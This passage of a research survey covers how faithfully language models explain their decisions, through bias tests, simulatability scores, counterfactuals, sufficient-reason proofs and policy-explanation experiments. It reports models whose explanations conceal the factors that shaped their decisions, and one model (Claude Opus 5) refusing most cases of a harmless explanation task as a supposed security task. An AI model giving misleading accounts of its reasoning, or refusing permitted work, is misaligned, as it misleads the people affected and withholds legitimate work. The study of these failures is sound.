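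In the same experiments, the models openly discussed many of the concepts that shifted their decisions, so those concepts did not count as unverbalized. Grok 4.1 Fast did this most. It mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and had no unverbalized biases in the university task.

However, a model can mention a factor without acknowledging its influence. In the loan task, Grok often noted a demographic fact and called it irrelevant. Under Arcuschin and colleagues' definition, such a denial counts as citing the concept. A model could therefore dismiss a factor that did affect its decision without that factor being labeled "unverbalized."

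To check their program, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to be biased and either to hide or to state the bias. The program detected 34 of 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. Real biases are harder to isolate because a new first name, for example, may suggest a different class or age as well as a different ethnicity. About a third of the reported effects also have 95% intervals that include zero. The pattern across tasks and models is therefore stronger evidence than any single figure.

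### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

The tests so far check whether an explanation mentions a particular factor. Mayne, Kang and colleagues instead test whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. For the second applicant, "she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown" suggests that the college would refuse her if she came from a modest one, but "she is a promising first-time applicant" does not suggest this.

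A *predictor* model sees a case and the tested model's answer, and has to predict the answer to a second, similar case, with or without the explanation. The researchers call their measure *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

> NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%. An NSG of 100% means that explanations made the predictions perfect, and a negative NSG means that they made them less accurate.

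The second case in each pair came from the same dataset as the first, so it was realistic. It differed from the first in one or two facts, so the test could reveal some joint effects that single changes miss. The test used 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five predictors judged 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. These models are newer than most of those in the other tests, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to theirs.

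The models' NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, which corresponds to a gain of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in plain accuracy. Average NSG also varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Larger Qwen models gave more informative explanations than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if the model that wrote it had no information about how the decision was made. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family.

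| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was better than an outsider's in all five families, which suggests that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. They might observe their own reasoning, or they might have learned facts about their behaviour in training. But an outsider's explanation gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so most of a high NSG may reflect good guesses about how any capable model would treat the case.

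Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were *highly misleading*, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 let it continue, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question.

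Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because models don't always answer the same question in the same way. The researchers ran two models repeatedly to estimate how much. By their estimate, a perfect predictor could reach an NSG of at most 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 34.9%. Random variation therefore accounts for a little over a third of the gap between Qwen's score and 100%, and about a seventh of Gemma's.

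### Counterfactuals from the model itself

Researchers can also ask the model what change to the input would reverse its decision. For Susan, a model might reply, "I would have refused her if she had failed the exam." This is a *self-generated counterfactual*. To check it, researchers give the altered file to the same model in a new conversation, where it can't see its earlier answer. The counterfactual is *valid* if the decision changes, and *minimal* if no smaller change would have been enough.

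Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used this check on counterfactuals and on two related kinds of explanation. In one, the model lists the words it couldn't decide without, and the researchers black them out. In the other, called a *redaction*, the model blacks out the words itself. If the explanation is faithful, the model should answer "unknown" when given the censored text. A model could pass by blacking out everything, although the researchers didn't observe this.

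No model or method was reliable throughout. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, counterfactuals worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. Llama 2's counterfactuals were faithful only for film reviews, while its word lists worked on two of the other tasks. These models date from 2023, and much stronger ones have replaced them. A failure also doesn't prove that a model can't explain itself, since a different prompt might have worked.

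Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) also tested minimality in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. Minimality is normally hard to test because nobody can try every possible edit to a text. They therefore used three small tasks with two to four facts per case, such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases, and they ran every model on all of them. This showed exactly which changes would reverse each decision, as with the 32 versions of Susan's form.

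When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, and OpenAI's o3 did so every time in all three tasks. But the changes were usually far larger than necessary. When asked to alter a house so that o3 would predict a price above $1.5 million, the model proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. This answer is true but tells the owner very little. On average, the models found a smallest sufficient change only 2.9% of the time.

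When the researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to change too little. In the income task, the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 36% on average. The valid ones were much closer to the minimum, but the models found a smallest sufficient change 14.9% of the time, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any task. An applicant who followed such advice would often get the same decision.

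The reasoning traces offer a clue to these failures. In a sample of 30 traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own decision on the altered case, and often wrote as if some other model would make it. Explicit instructions to predict its own behaviour raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures, at least for the strongest models, since o3 always identified which of four cases was closest to a given case in a separate test. Unstable decisions don't explain them either. With Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals in the income task remained invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question.

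The seven models also included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the makers of the three commercial models have since replaced them. The successors may not fail at the same rate. But greater general ability may not be enough to lower that rate, because Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its results.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about model size in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, both now superseded, to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to change the labels the models themselves had given. The share of successful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that human annotators had marked as evidence.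 Most edits stayed close to the original text.

A successful edit doesn't necessarily show self-knowledge. Replacing "excellent" with "terrible" would change almost any competent reader's view of a review, and Madsen and colleagues note that a model could pass their check just by imitating people well in both steps. Kalyvas and colleagues found that evidence can become more human-like but less faithful. When they had the models identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and agreed better with the human annotations, but they changed the models' decisions less often.

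Kalyvas and colleagues also compared each edit with the original text, while Mayne, Kearns and colleagues compared it with the smallest edit that would have changed the decision. By the first measure, a five-word edit to a long review counts as close to the original even if changing one word would have been enough.

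## Which kinds of unfaithfulness each method can detect

A tester who changes an application and runs the model again learns about one altered case. A sufficiency proof covers every case that shares the stated facts. To compare the two methods, suppose that someone has already turned the model's explanation into a set of features, so that "she passed the exam and has high grades" becomes {E, G}. If an explanation misstates a fact, for example by crediting Susan with work experience, anyone can catch the error by reading her file. An explanation that cites only true facts can still fail in five ways:

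- *Omission*: it leaves out a fact on which the decision depended.
- *Irrelevant citation*: it includes a fact that occurs in none of the decision's sufficient reasons.
- *Padding*: it includes more facts than a sufficient reason needs, even if each of them is relevant.
- *Hidden protected feature*: it gives acceptable grounds, although the system also responds to a feature it ought not to use.
- *False process*: it describes steps that the system never took.

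### Omission

"She passed the exam" is an incomplete explanation of Susan's admission, because she also needed either her grades or her hometown. Changing her other four facts one at a time doesn't reveal this, because the college still admits her in every case. The sufficiency check reveals it by holding only the exam result fixed and finding an applicant who passed but is rejected, a first-time applicant with low grades, no work experience and a modest hometown.

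For yes-or-no features, changing one fact reverses the decision exactly when that fact is in every sufficient reason. If some sufficient reason doesn't contain the fact, that reason still holds after the change, so the decision stays the same. If every sufficient reason contains it, the other facts together are not sufficient, so changing this fact reverses the decision. Changing one fact at a time therefore identifies E for Susan, and E and R for the second applicant, who has low grades. {E, R} is the correct reason for the second applicant, but {E} is not sufficient for Susan. In general, the facts found this way form a sufficient reason only if the decision has no other.

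Many decisions have more than one sufficient reason. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied GlassGate, a set of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's requests to use tools such as email. The rules cover 124,416 possible requests, few enough to compute every sufficient reason exactly. For 52% of these requests, the decision has more than one sufficient reason. A search that cites any feature that reverses the decision when changed alone found an exact reason only about half the time. The researchers wrote the rules to overlap, so decisions with more than one sufficient reason may be less common in other systems.

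Changing several facts together helps only if the tester chooses the right ones. Only one of the 16 combinations of Susan's four unmentioned facts leads to a refusal, and a tester who tried ten different combinations at random would miss it more than a third of the time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* criticises earlier tests for varying a single concept, and its own pairs of cases differ in up to two facts. Two changes would be enough to get Susan refused, but a first-time applicant with high grades, work experience and a rich hometown would be refused only after losing all three of those advantages.

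Changing more facts can also hide an effect. One of Darwiche and Hirth's examples amounts to a college that admits anyone who passed the exam and gave matching answers to two yes-or-no questions. Changing either answer reverses the decision, but changing both restores it. A sufficiency proof avoids these problems because it shows that no combination is a counterexample. An input-changing test can prove that an explanation is incomplete but not that it is complete. However, it also works on a chatbot, which is a great practical advantage.

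*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that an explanation that omits something may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a few sentences can't hold everything in a large computation. In one experiment, a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer led models to choose it, and the researchers sampled many reasoning traces for each question. For Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor was close to 90%, while for two Llama models it stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the question's metadata or was a mark beside an option, sampling more traces made little difference. A user normally gets one trace, so a mention in another sample does little to help them.

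Sufficiency is a clearer standard for how much an explanation may leave out. {E, G} omits three facts about Susan and still guarantees her admission. {E} omits too much, because the guarantee also requires at least one of her grades and her hometown.

### When one true reason conceals another

"She passed the exam and has high grades" passes the sufficiency check, which shows only that these facts were enough for the decision. The check does not rule out that the system also relies on hometowns, because the exam and hometown together, {E, R}, are sufficient too.

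An input-changing test may wrongly count against an explanation that gives a sufficient reason. According to *From Plausible to Actionable*, an explanation does not reflect the true basis of a decision if the decision stays the same when a tester masks the features the explanation cites. This doesn't follow when the decision has more than one sufficient reason. The college described earlier admits anyone with high grades, and also anyone with both work experience and a rich hometown. An applicant with all three would still get in if her grades were masked, even though high grades are a sufficient reason for admitting her.

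The paper itself points out that such tests assume the parts of an input contribute independently, but Susan's grades and hometown do not. It adds that a language model may answer differently when asked the same question twice, or when someone removes a comma. A tester could easily mistake this variation for the effect of the changed fact.

A concealed reason matters most to someone who wants to act on the explanation. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. They have net assets above the $100,000 limit and own a suitable home, either of which is enough for a refusal. A language model's explanation included only the assets. That reason is true and sufficient, but if the family reduced their assets below the limit and reapplied, the agency would still refuse them because of the home.

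By the duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations, changing the cited facts can reverse a refusal only if they include at least one fact from every sufficient reason. A single sufficient reason meets this condition only if it shares a fact with each of the others. The two reasons for refusing the family share no facts, so neither alone is enough as advice on how to reverse the refusal.

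Arunkumar encoded seven sets of rules, four for computer access and three for US benefits. Under the food assistance rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 possible refusals have more than one sufficient reason, as do 3,246 of the 3,428 under the federal student aid rules. These figures count possible cases, not real applicants. In six of the seven sets, when a refusal had several reasons, acting on just one almost never helped.

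Twenty language models then explained refusals of this kind. Among the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one correct reason in full, 37% cited nothing that the applicant could change to get a different decision. The correctness of the stated reasons predicted their usefulness no better than chance. A sufficiency check would have the same weakness, because it also tests correctness.

### Irrelevant facts and padding

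An explanation that lists every fact in Susan's file is sufficient by definition, so a sufficiency check must also test whether each cited fact can be removed. The explanation {E, F, G} is still sufficient without F. The explanation {E, G, R} is still sufficient without G or without R, but not without both.

F and R are both surplus, but in different ways. F occurs in none of Susan's sufficient reasons, so citing her first application is misleading. R occurs in one of them, so {E, G, R} is longer than necessary but not misleading. Removing facts does not distinguish the two cases. To tell them apart, we need the complete reason, E and (G or R), or a separate check of whether the fact is relevant, which can be much harder to compute.

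A longer explanation may tell Susan more than a shorter one. "You passed the exam, and either your grades or your hometown would have been enough" cites three facts and describes her position exactly. Reducing that sentence to the set {E, G, R} loses the "either", so the explanation seems to include an unnecessary fact.

If changing a cited fact by itself changes the decision, the fact is in every sufficient reason, so it is neither irrelevant nor padding. If the decision stays the same, the fact is either irrelevant, like F, or one of several alternatives, like G, and the test does not show which. Deleting every cited fact that failed this test would cut {E, F, G} down to {E}, turning a padded explanation into an insufficient one.

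Readers can't be expected to spot irrelevant facts by judging whether they seem plausible. One GlassGate rule blocks requests that would send login credentials to a public or unknown site. Such a request might also contain personal data or come from someone with past violations, and both facts would look natural in an audit log even if neither contributed to the decision. On average, a blocked request has 3.55 facts that match part of some blocking rule but aren't in any of the decision's sufficient reasons, and 91% of blocked requests have at least two such facts.

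Arunkumar and colleagues measure padding by subtracting the size of the shortest sufficient reason from the number of cited facts. A positive result doesn't always mean that any cited fact is unnecessary. The deletion algorithm returns reasons with no unnecessary facts, but they average above zero on this measure because they are not always the shortest.

### Protected features and bias

The explanation "exam and grades" is sufficient and has no padding, but it gives no hint that the college's rule uses hometowns. The full list of sufficient reasons does reveal this. Darwiche and Hirth proved two results about it:

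- A decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.
- A classifier is biased, meaning that it makes at least one biased decision, exactly when some decision has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature.

By their definition, a decision is biased if changing only protected features could reverse it. If at least one sufficient reason contains no protected feature, that reason still holds after any such change, so the decision is unbiased. If every sufficient reason contains a protected feature, then all the unprotected facts together are not sufficient, because any sufficient set contains a sufficient reason. Some other case must therefore have the same unprotected facts but a different decision. It differs from the original only in protected features, so the decision is biased.

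The second applicant's admission is biased because her only sufficient reason, {E, R}, contains the protected feature R. Susan's admission is unbiased because one of her sufficient reasons, {E, G}, contains no protected feature. However, her other sufficient reason, {E, R}, proves that the college's rule makes a biased decision about someone else.

We can find that person from Susan's reasons. Because {E, R} is a sufficient reason, the exam is not enough by itself, so the college must refuse someone who passed it. That applicant can't come from a rich hometown, because {E, R} guarantees admission. If we change only her hometown to a rich one, the college must admit her. Under the college's rule, she is a first-time applicant with low grades, no work experience and a modest hometown. With a rich hometown, she becomes the second applicant. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020)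 presents this as a general method, in which an unbiased decision can prove that a classifier is biased.

If there is only one protected feature and it has two values, changing it in the file is a complete test of whether that decision is biased. With two protected features, changing one at a time can miss bias. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that requires good grades and at least one of three other things: passing the exam, being male or coming from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, is male and comes from a rich hometown, but he failed the exam. His sufficient reasons are his grades with his gender, and his grades with his hometown. Both contain a protected feature, so his admission is biased. But the college would still admit him if only his gender or only his hometown were different, so an auditor who tested the two separately would not detect the bias.

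A classifier can be biased even when no protected feature appears in the sufficient reasons for a particular decision. If Susan came from a modest hometown, the only sufficient reason for the decision about her would be {E, G}, which doesn't include her hometown, but the college's rule would be just as biased.

### What many decisions can show

We have to look at more than one applicant to find out how often hometowns matter. The 32 possible applicants form 16 pairs that differ only in hometown. The decision changes in only one pair, the one that contains the second applicant. In eight pairs both applicants failed the exam, and in the other seven both have another advantage that is enough for admission. If all combinations were equally common, a rich hometown would raise the admission rate from 7 in 16 to 8 in 16, about six percentage points. At a college where most applicants have high grades,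 the effect would be much smaller.

Arcuschin and colleagues measure such effects in language models by comparing decisions on many paired files. This can reveal things that a proof about one decision can't:

- It shows how much a feature matters among the people who apply, whereas Susan's sufficient reasons show only that the hometown matters to someone.
- It can detect influences that nobody included in the feature space, such as the formal tone of a loan application.
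- It can measure a small shift in a model that answers partly at random, where no set of facts may be strictly sufficient for the decision.

The statistical test can also miss unfaithfulness because it detects only an average shift in one direction. If a rich hometown helped first-time applicants as often as it harmed returning ones, the effects would cancel out and the test would find nothing, even though the sufficient reasons for any one affected applicant would include the hometown. The method also depends on a program to suggest the right concept and change nothing else. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed concepts because changing them in the files would have altered other things.

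A single run that finds no bias is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. When the researchers repeated the loan test five times with one model, they found an effect of gender in all five runs but an effect of English proficiency in only four. Even from a reliable average, Susan could not learn whether her own admission depended on her hometown.

### The same decisions by different processes

Suppose two colleges, North and South, both use the admissions rule. After checking the exam, North looks at the grades and considers the hometown only if the grades are low. South looks at the hometown and considers the grades only if the hometown is modest. Both then consider work experience and earlier applications if needed. They make the same decision about all 32 kinds of applicant.

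Both colleges write to Susan: "You passed the exam, and your high grades then settled the matter." North's letter is true, but South's describes a process that did not occur, because nobody there looked at her grades.

A sufficiency proof can't distinguish the two letters, because a sufficient set is defined only in terms of the classifier's decisions. Two systems that make the same decision in every case have the same sufficient reasons, contrastive explanations and biased decisions. Changing the input doesn't help either, since both colleges respond to every change in the same way.

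Researchers rely on this fact when they translate a Bayesian network into a logical formula. The formula has the same sufficient reasons as the network, even though it doesn't multiply probabilities.

GlassGate, another example, checks eight blocking rules in order and stops at the first match. Reordering the rules would change which one stops some requests, but would not change any decision. "Rule 1 blocked this request" could therefore become false while all the sufficient reasons stayed the same.

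Telling such processes apart requires intervening on a step between the input and the decision. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) discusses *preemption*, in which two routes could each have produced an outcome but one prevents the other from operating. In its loan example, changing the applicant's gender doesn't change the decision, because it also changes the result of a later check. Changing gender while holding that result at its actual value does change the decision, which identifies gender as a cause. No intervention of this kind identifies the applicant's credit as a cause.

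Access to a system's internal parts isn't enough by itself to show which explanation of its answers is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a system that copies its input to two parts, A and B, and answers yes if either is on. Each part reproduces every answer when the other is switched off, so comparing outputs can't settle whether A or B is the right explanation. Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't help either, because the two are equally small. Intervening on single parts does help. If A alone produced the answers, switching it off would turn every yes into a no, but B keeps the answers the same. This rules out A as the whole explanation, and the same test rules out B. For large networks, finding a set of interventions that settles such questions is an open problem.

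Editing a reasoning trace also intervenes on an intermediate step, but it tests only whether the answer depends on the text.

### Is consistency enough?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) make a similar argument about tests for narrated reasons in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. Most of these tests change a model's input and check whether its answers and explanations still fit together. Parcalabescu and Frank call this *self-consistency* and regard it as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model could produce its answer and a matching explanation through different internal processes, which might not even share parameters. They conclude that researchers should not claim that such tests measure faithfulness.

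Existing tests gave widely varying results on the same 11 models and tasks. On one task, the share of LLaMA 2-7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, often scored either 0% or 100% because it didn't react to the changes the tests made. These results show that the tests don't all measure the same thing. Some check whether the explanation names an influential word and others check whether the answer depends on the trace, so their disagreement doesn't mean that every test is uninformative.

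Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. This comes closer to the model's processing, but they classify it as a measure of self-consistency too.

One could avoid the problem by assuming that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* identifies several tests that rely on this assumption and leaves open whether it is true. North and South are a counterexample, at least if the order of the steps and the facts consulted count as part of the reasoning.

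*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* holds that people use explanations to understand how a model will treat similar cases, so it counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, takes a related view of reasoning traces. It proposes changing the factors that a trace describes as decisive and checking whether the model then behaves as the trace implied.

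Certified reasons do well by this standard. {E, G} predicts admission with certainty for 8 of the 32 possible applicants, and Susan's complete reason does so for 12. Someone can work out which changes would have led the college to reject Susan without knowing the order in which it read her file. The reply to Parcalabescu and Frank is convincing for that purpose.

It is less convincing when the process itself matters. The EU Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and South's letter would not provide one. Also, two processes that agree on every listed case may disagree on a new one. If Susan's file arrived without her grades, South could admit her immediately, while North would have to wait for them.

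The measure in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is also an average over many cases, and the paper acknowledges that this may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee. Its experiments used models with no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and it is unknown whether the results carry over to models that try to hide their reasoning.

Usefulness in a broader sense is even weaker evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. These highlights would help users make better decisions but would misrepresent how the system reached its answers.

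The table shows which of the five failures each method can detect, using explanations of Susan's admission as examples. The proofs column assumes an exact description of the classifier and treats trying to remove each cited fact as part of the method.

| Failure and example | Sufficiency proof | Changing one fact at a time | Paired changes in many files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: "exam" | Detects it whenever the stated facts are not sufficient | Misses it here; detects it only if the missing fact is in every sufficient reason | Can show that an unmentioned fact shifts decisions, but not whether it affected Susan's |
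| Irrelevant citation: "exam, grades and first application" | Shows that the first application is surplus; the complete reason shows that it is irrelevant | Cannot distinguish an irrelevant fact from one of several alternatives | Can suggest that a fact seldom matters, but not that it never does |
| Padding: "exam, grades and hometown" | Detects it | Cannot show whether the grades and the hometown are both surplus | Does not test for it |
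| Hidden protected feature: "exam and grades" | Misses it if the check covers only the stated reason; the complete reason reveals it | Misses it for Susan, but would detect it for the second applicant | Detects it if the feature shifts enough decisions in one direction |
| False process: "your grades settled the matter", from South | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |

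## Checking a stated reason against an exact reference

The comparison of methods above took for granted that someone had already turned an explanation into a set of features. With that step included, a full check of a stated reason goes as follows:

1. Read the account and list the features it gives as reasons. Call this set X.
2. Ask a solver for a case that has the instance's values on X but gets a different decision. If there is one, X is not sufficient, and the case is a counterexample.
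3. If there is none, try leaving out each feature in X in turn. If the others are still sufficient, the account is padded.
4. If every feature has to stay, X is a sufficient reason.

An account that cites three features needs at most four solver checks, however many features the classifier has.

Suppose the college tells Susan, "Your high grades earned you your place." Then X is {G}, and the solver returns an applicant with high grades who failed the exam. The college refuses that applicant under its rule.

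Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) ran such checks in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They checked the output of LIME and Anchor, two popular programs that explain a decision by exploring similar cases. Both programs produce lists of features, so there was no prose to interpret. The classifiers were *boosted trees*, which add up scores from many small decision trees for each class and choose the class with the highest total.

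In a toy example, the model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor's explanation was that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. The same is true of a toad in the dataset, which the model classifies as an amphibian. Among the features the model uses, the toad differs from the viper only in lacking a tail and venom, so the counterexample also points to what the explanation lacked. The repaired explanation is that the animal has a backbone and a tail but no feathers, milk, fins or legs. According to the model's scores, venom would work equally well in place of the tail.

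The repair uses the deletion algorithm but first tries to drop the features that the explanation did not cite, so the cited ones tend to survive. For Susan, it would turn "your high grades" into the exam and the grades, and "your hometown" into the exam and the hometown. The repaired explanation is true, but whoever wrote the original still chooses which of the true reasons to give.

On four of five datasets, between 80% and 99.7% of Anchor's explanations were insufficient. On the fifth, a loan dataset, 3% were. LIME's figures were 61% to 94% on the same four datasets and 24% on the loan dataset. A check took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average. The standard is stricter than the one Anchor and LIME are designed to meet, because they describe the model only near the case in question, while the proof covers every combination of values.

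### Turning prose into features

The first step is the weakest for a narrated reason. Suppose a language model writes, "Although Susan has no work experience, her strong academic record carried her application." The sentence mentions work experience, but as a point against her. "Strong academic record" might mean only her grades, {G}, or her grades and the exam, {E, G}. The explanation fails the check under the first reading and passes under the second, and a solver can't determine which reading is right.

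*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much such choices matter even in a simpler task, deciding whether a reasoning trace acknowledges one known hint. The paper compares the two procedures described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 and a phrase search backed by three other models. Their results differed most for the hint that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. The phrase search and its backup models found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of 2,034 traces, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 53.9%. In 883 traces only the phrase search and its backup models found one, and in two only Claude Sonnet 4 did.

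In a typical disputed trace, the model mentions the professor's suggestion, works through the question and reports reaching the same answer. The phrase search counts the mention, but Claude Sonnet 4 tended to conclude that the model had reached its answer independently and that the suggestion wasn't a reason for it. Young considers both readings defensible and had no human labels to compare them with.

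Across all hints, the two procedures agreed on 73% of traces. If two readers agreed that often on each of the five facts in an account of Susan's admission, and their disagreements were independent, they would extract the same set of features only 21% of the time. A short letter should be easier to interpret than a long trace, but the chance of a mistake still grows with the number of features.

One safeguard is to translate the explanation into logic in two ways and compare the results. *SymDiag* (2026) describes a system that does this for each step of a reasoning trace and flags steps where the results conflict, to separate translation errors from reasoning errors. If one translation of Susan's explanation gave {G} and the other {E, G}, the conflict would be a reason to ask what "academic record" meant. However, both translations can contain the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't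 prove them right.

A simpler solution is to make the explainer list its reasons as named features next to the prose. The check then covers the list, but someone who reads only the prose has no guarantee that it gives the same reasons.

The solver's steps can also be wrong, because they depend on the feature space. In the earlier example, local schools give high grades only to students who passed the exam. A solver that wasn't given this fact would wrongly reject "your high grades earned you your place".

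### Explaining a policy by querying it

The GlassGate experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues avoids the translation problem by scoring only a list of features. Each request to GlassGate has ten features: the tool, the access level requested, the destination, three flags for personal, credential and financial data, the caller's authorisation and role, the declared intent, and the number of past violations. The 124,416 requests are all the possible combinations of these features' values.

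The explainer is a language model that receives one request, the decision on it and the possible values of each feature. It never sees the policy. It has 30 turns, and in each it can do one of three things:

- *Probe*: change some values and learn the decision on the altered request.
- *Check*: name a set of features and learn whether it is sufficient.
- *Answer*: commit to a set of features and finish.

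In one case, an analyst with no authorisation and two past violations tried to email personal data and login credentials to a public web domain, with a declared intent of "destructive". GlassGate blocked the request. The only sufficient reason consists of the email tool, the public destination and the credentials. The personal data, the violations and the destructive intent are irrelevant.

Claude Sonnet 5 found by probing that removing the credentials or changing the destination would get the request through. It checked those two features together, but they weren't sufficient. Adding the personal data wasn't enough either, and it ended with an empty answer, never having checked a set that included the tool. The check returns only "sufficient" or "not sufficient", and a counterexample would have been more helpful. Any allowed request with the same credentials and destination must use a different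 tool, so comparing it with the original would have drawn attention to the missing feature.

The table gives results for the three models that answered all 120 test cases. An answer is exact if it is one of the decision's sufficient reasons, with no missing or unnecessary features. For the last column, the researchers added an instruction to remove any unnecessary features from the answer.

| Model | Exact | Sufficient | Exact, with the added instruction |
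|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 75% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 94% | 43% |

Flash-Lite and Haiku failed in different ways. Flash-Lite's answers nearly always guaranteed the decision, but they contained about two more features than the shortest sufficient reason, and on average almost a third of the features it cited were irrelevant. Haiku cited few irrelevant features, but a quarter of its answers left out something essential. The added instruction addresses unnecessary features, which helps explain why Flash-Lite gained the most from it.

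Sonnet's score mainly reflects a formatting problem. In 55 of the 120 cases, it twice replied in prose instead of the required format, so the test program recorded an empty answer. It was exact in 92% of the other 65 cases, but these were easier, and Haiku scored 95% on them. A fourth model, Claude Opus 5, declined most cases because it took them for a security task. It was exact in all 21 that it answered, which were also easier than average. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

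For comparison, Arunkumar and colleagues ran two mechanical methods on 64 of the cases. Changing one feature at a time gave an exact reason in 52% of cases. The deletion algorithm gave one every time, with only ten checks. With the added instruction, Haiku reached 81% on the same cases, using about nine probes and nine checks per case. The models had the same tool as the deletion algorithm and three times as many turns as it needs, so their errors came from how they searched, not from a lack of available information.

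Explaining why GlassGate allowed a request is harder than explaining why it blocked one. GlassGate blocks a request if any one rule matches, so a sufficient reason for a block contains two or three features. It allows a request only if none of the eight blocking rules match, so a sufficient reason for allowing one contains three to six.

The researchers also used published policies, such as one for a streaming service. Without the added instruction, Haiku was exact in 44% of the streaming cases. With it, Haiku was exact in all 47 cases from three of these policies, including the streaming one. They also trained small models on the task, but these did less well on policies they had not seen in training.

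In all these cases, the language model explains a decision that a separate program made. A good score shows that the model can run experiments and report the result, but not that it can explain its own decisions. It might be worse at that, or better if models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack, as the results of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* suggest they do.

### Grading claims about an environment

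The decision being explained is sometimes one step in a longer task, such as a robot's choice to turn left. Such a step is usually explained by its consequences, for example that turning right would have risked a fall. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests whether language models get these consequences right. Its exact reference is a *model checker*, a program that explores every state a system can reach and computes the exact probability of an outcome, such as reaching a goal.

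They used seven small environments. In one, an agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid with holes in it. Others include a river-crossing puzzle, a simple stock market, a workshop schedule and the control of a dam's water level. For each state, the model checker computes the best achievable chance of success, and the chance after each possible action if the agent acts optimally from then on. The researchers then put questions like these to the language models:

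- How likely is success from this state?
- Which available action is best, and which is worst?
- Is there a state in this group from which success is impossible?
- Which of these two states is safer?

They favoured questions that should be difficult, such as comparisons between two states with nearly equal chances. The models had to reply in a fixed format, so again nothing had to be translated from prose.

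Qwen3.5 scored 0.85 on average, Gemma 4 31B 0.70 and Gemma 3 1B 0.43, while random answers scored 0.51. On randomly chosen questions, Gemma 3 1B scored 0.55 and random answers 0.54, so the model fell below chance only on the harder selection of questions. Scores also differed widely between environments. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river-crossing puzzle, a classic that it may well have seen in training, but only 0.59 on the workshop schedule. In several environments, random answers scored exactly 0 or 1 on the comparisons between two states, so some of the averages probably include results from very few questions.

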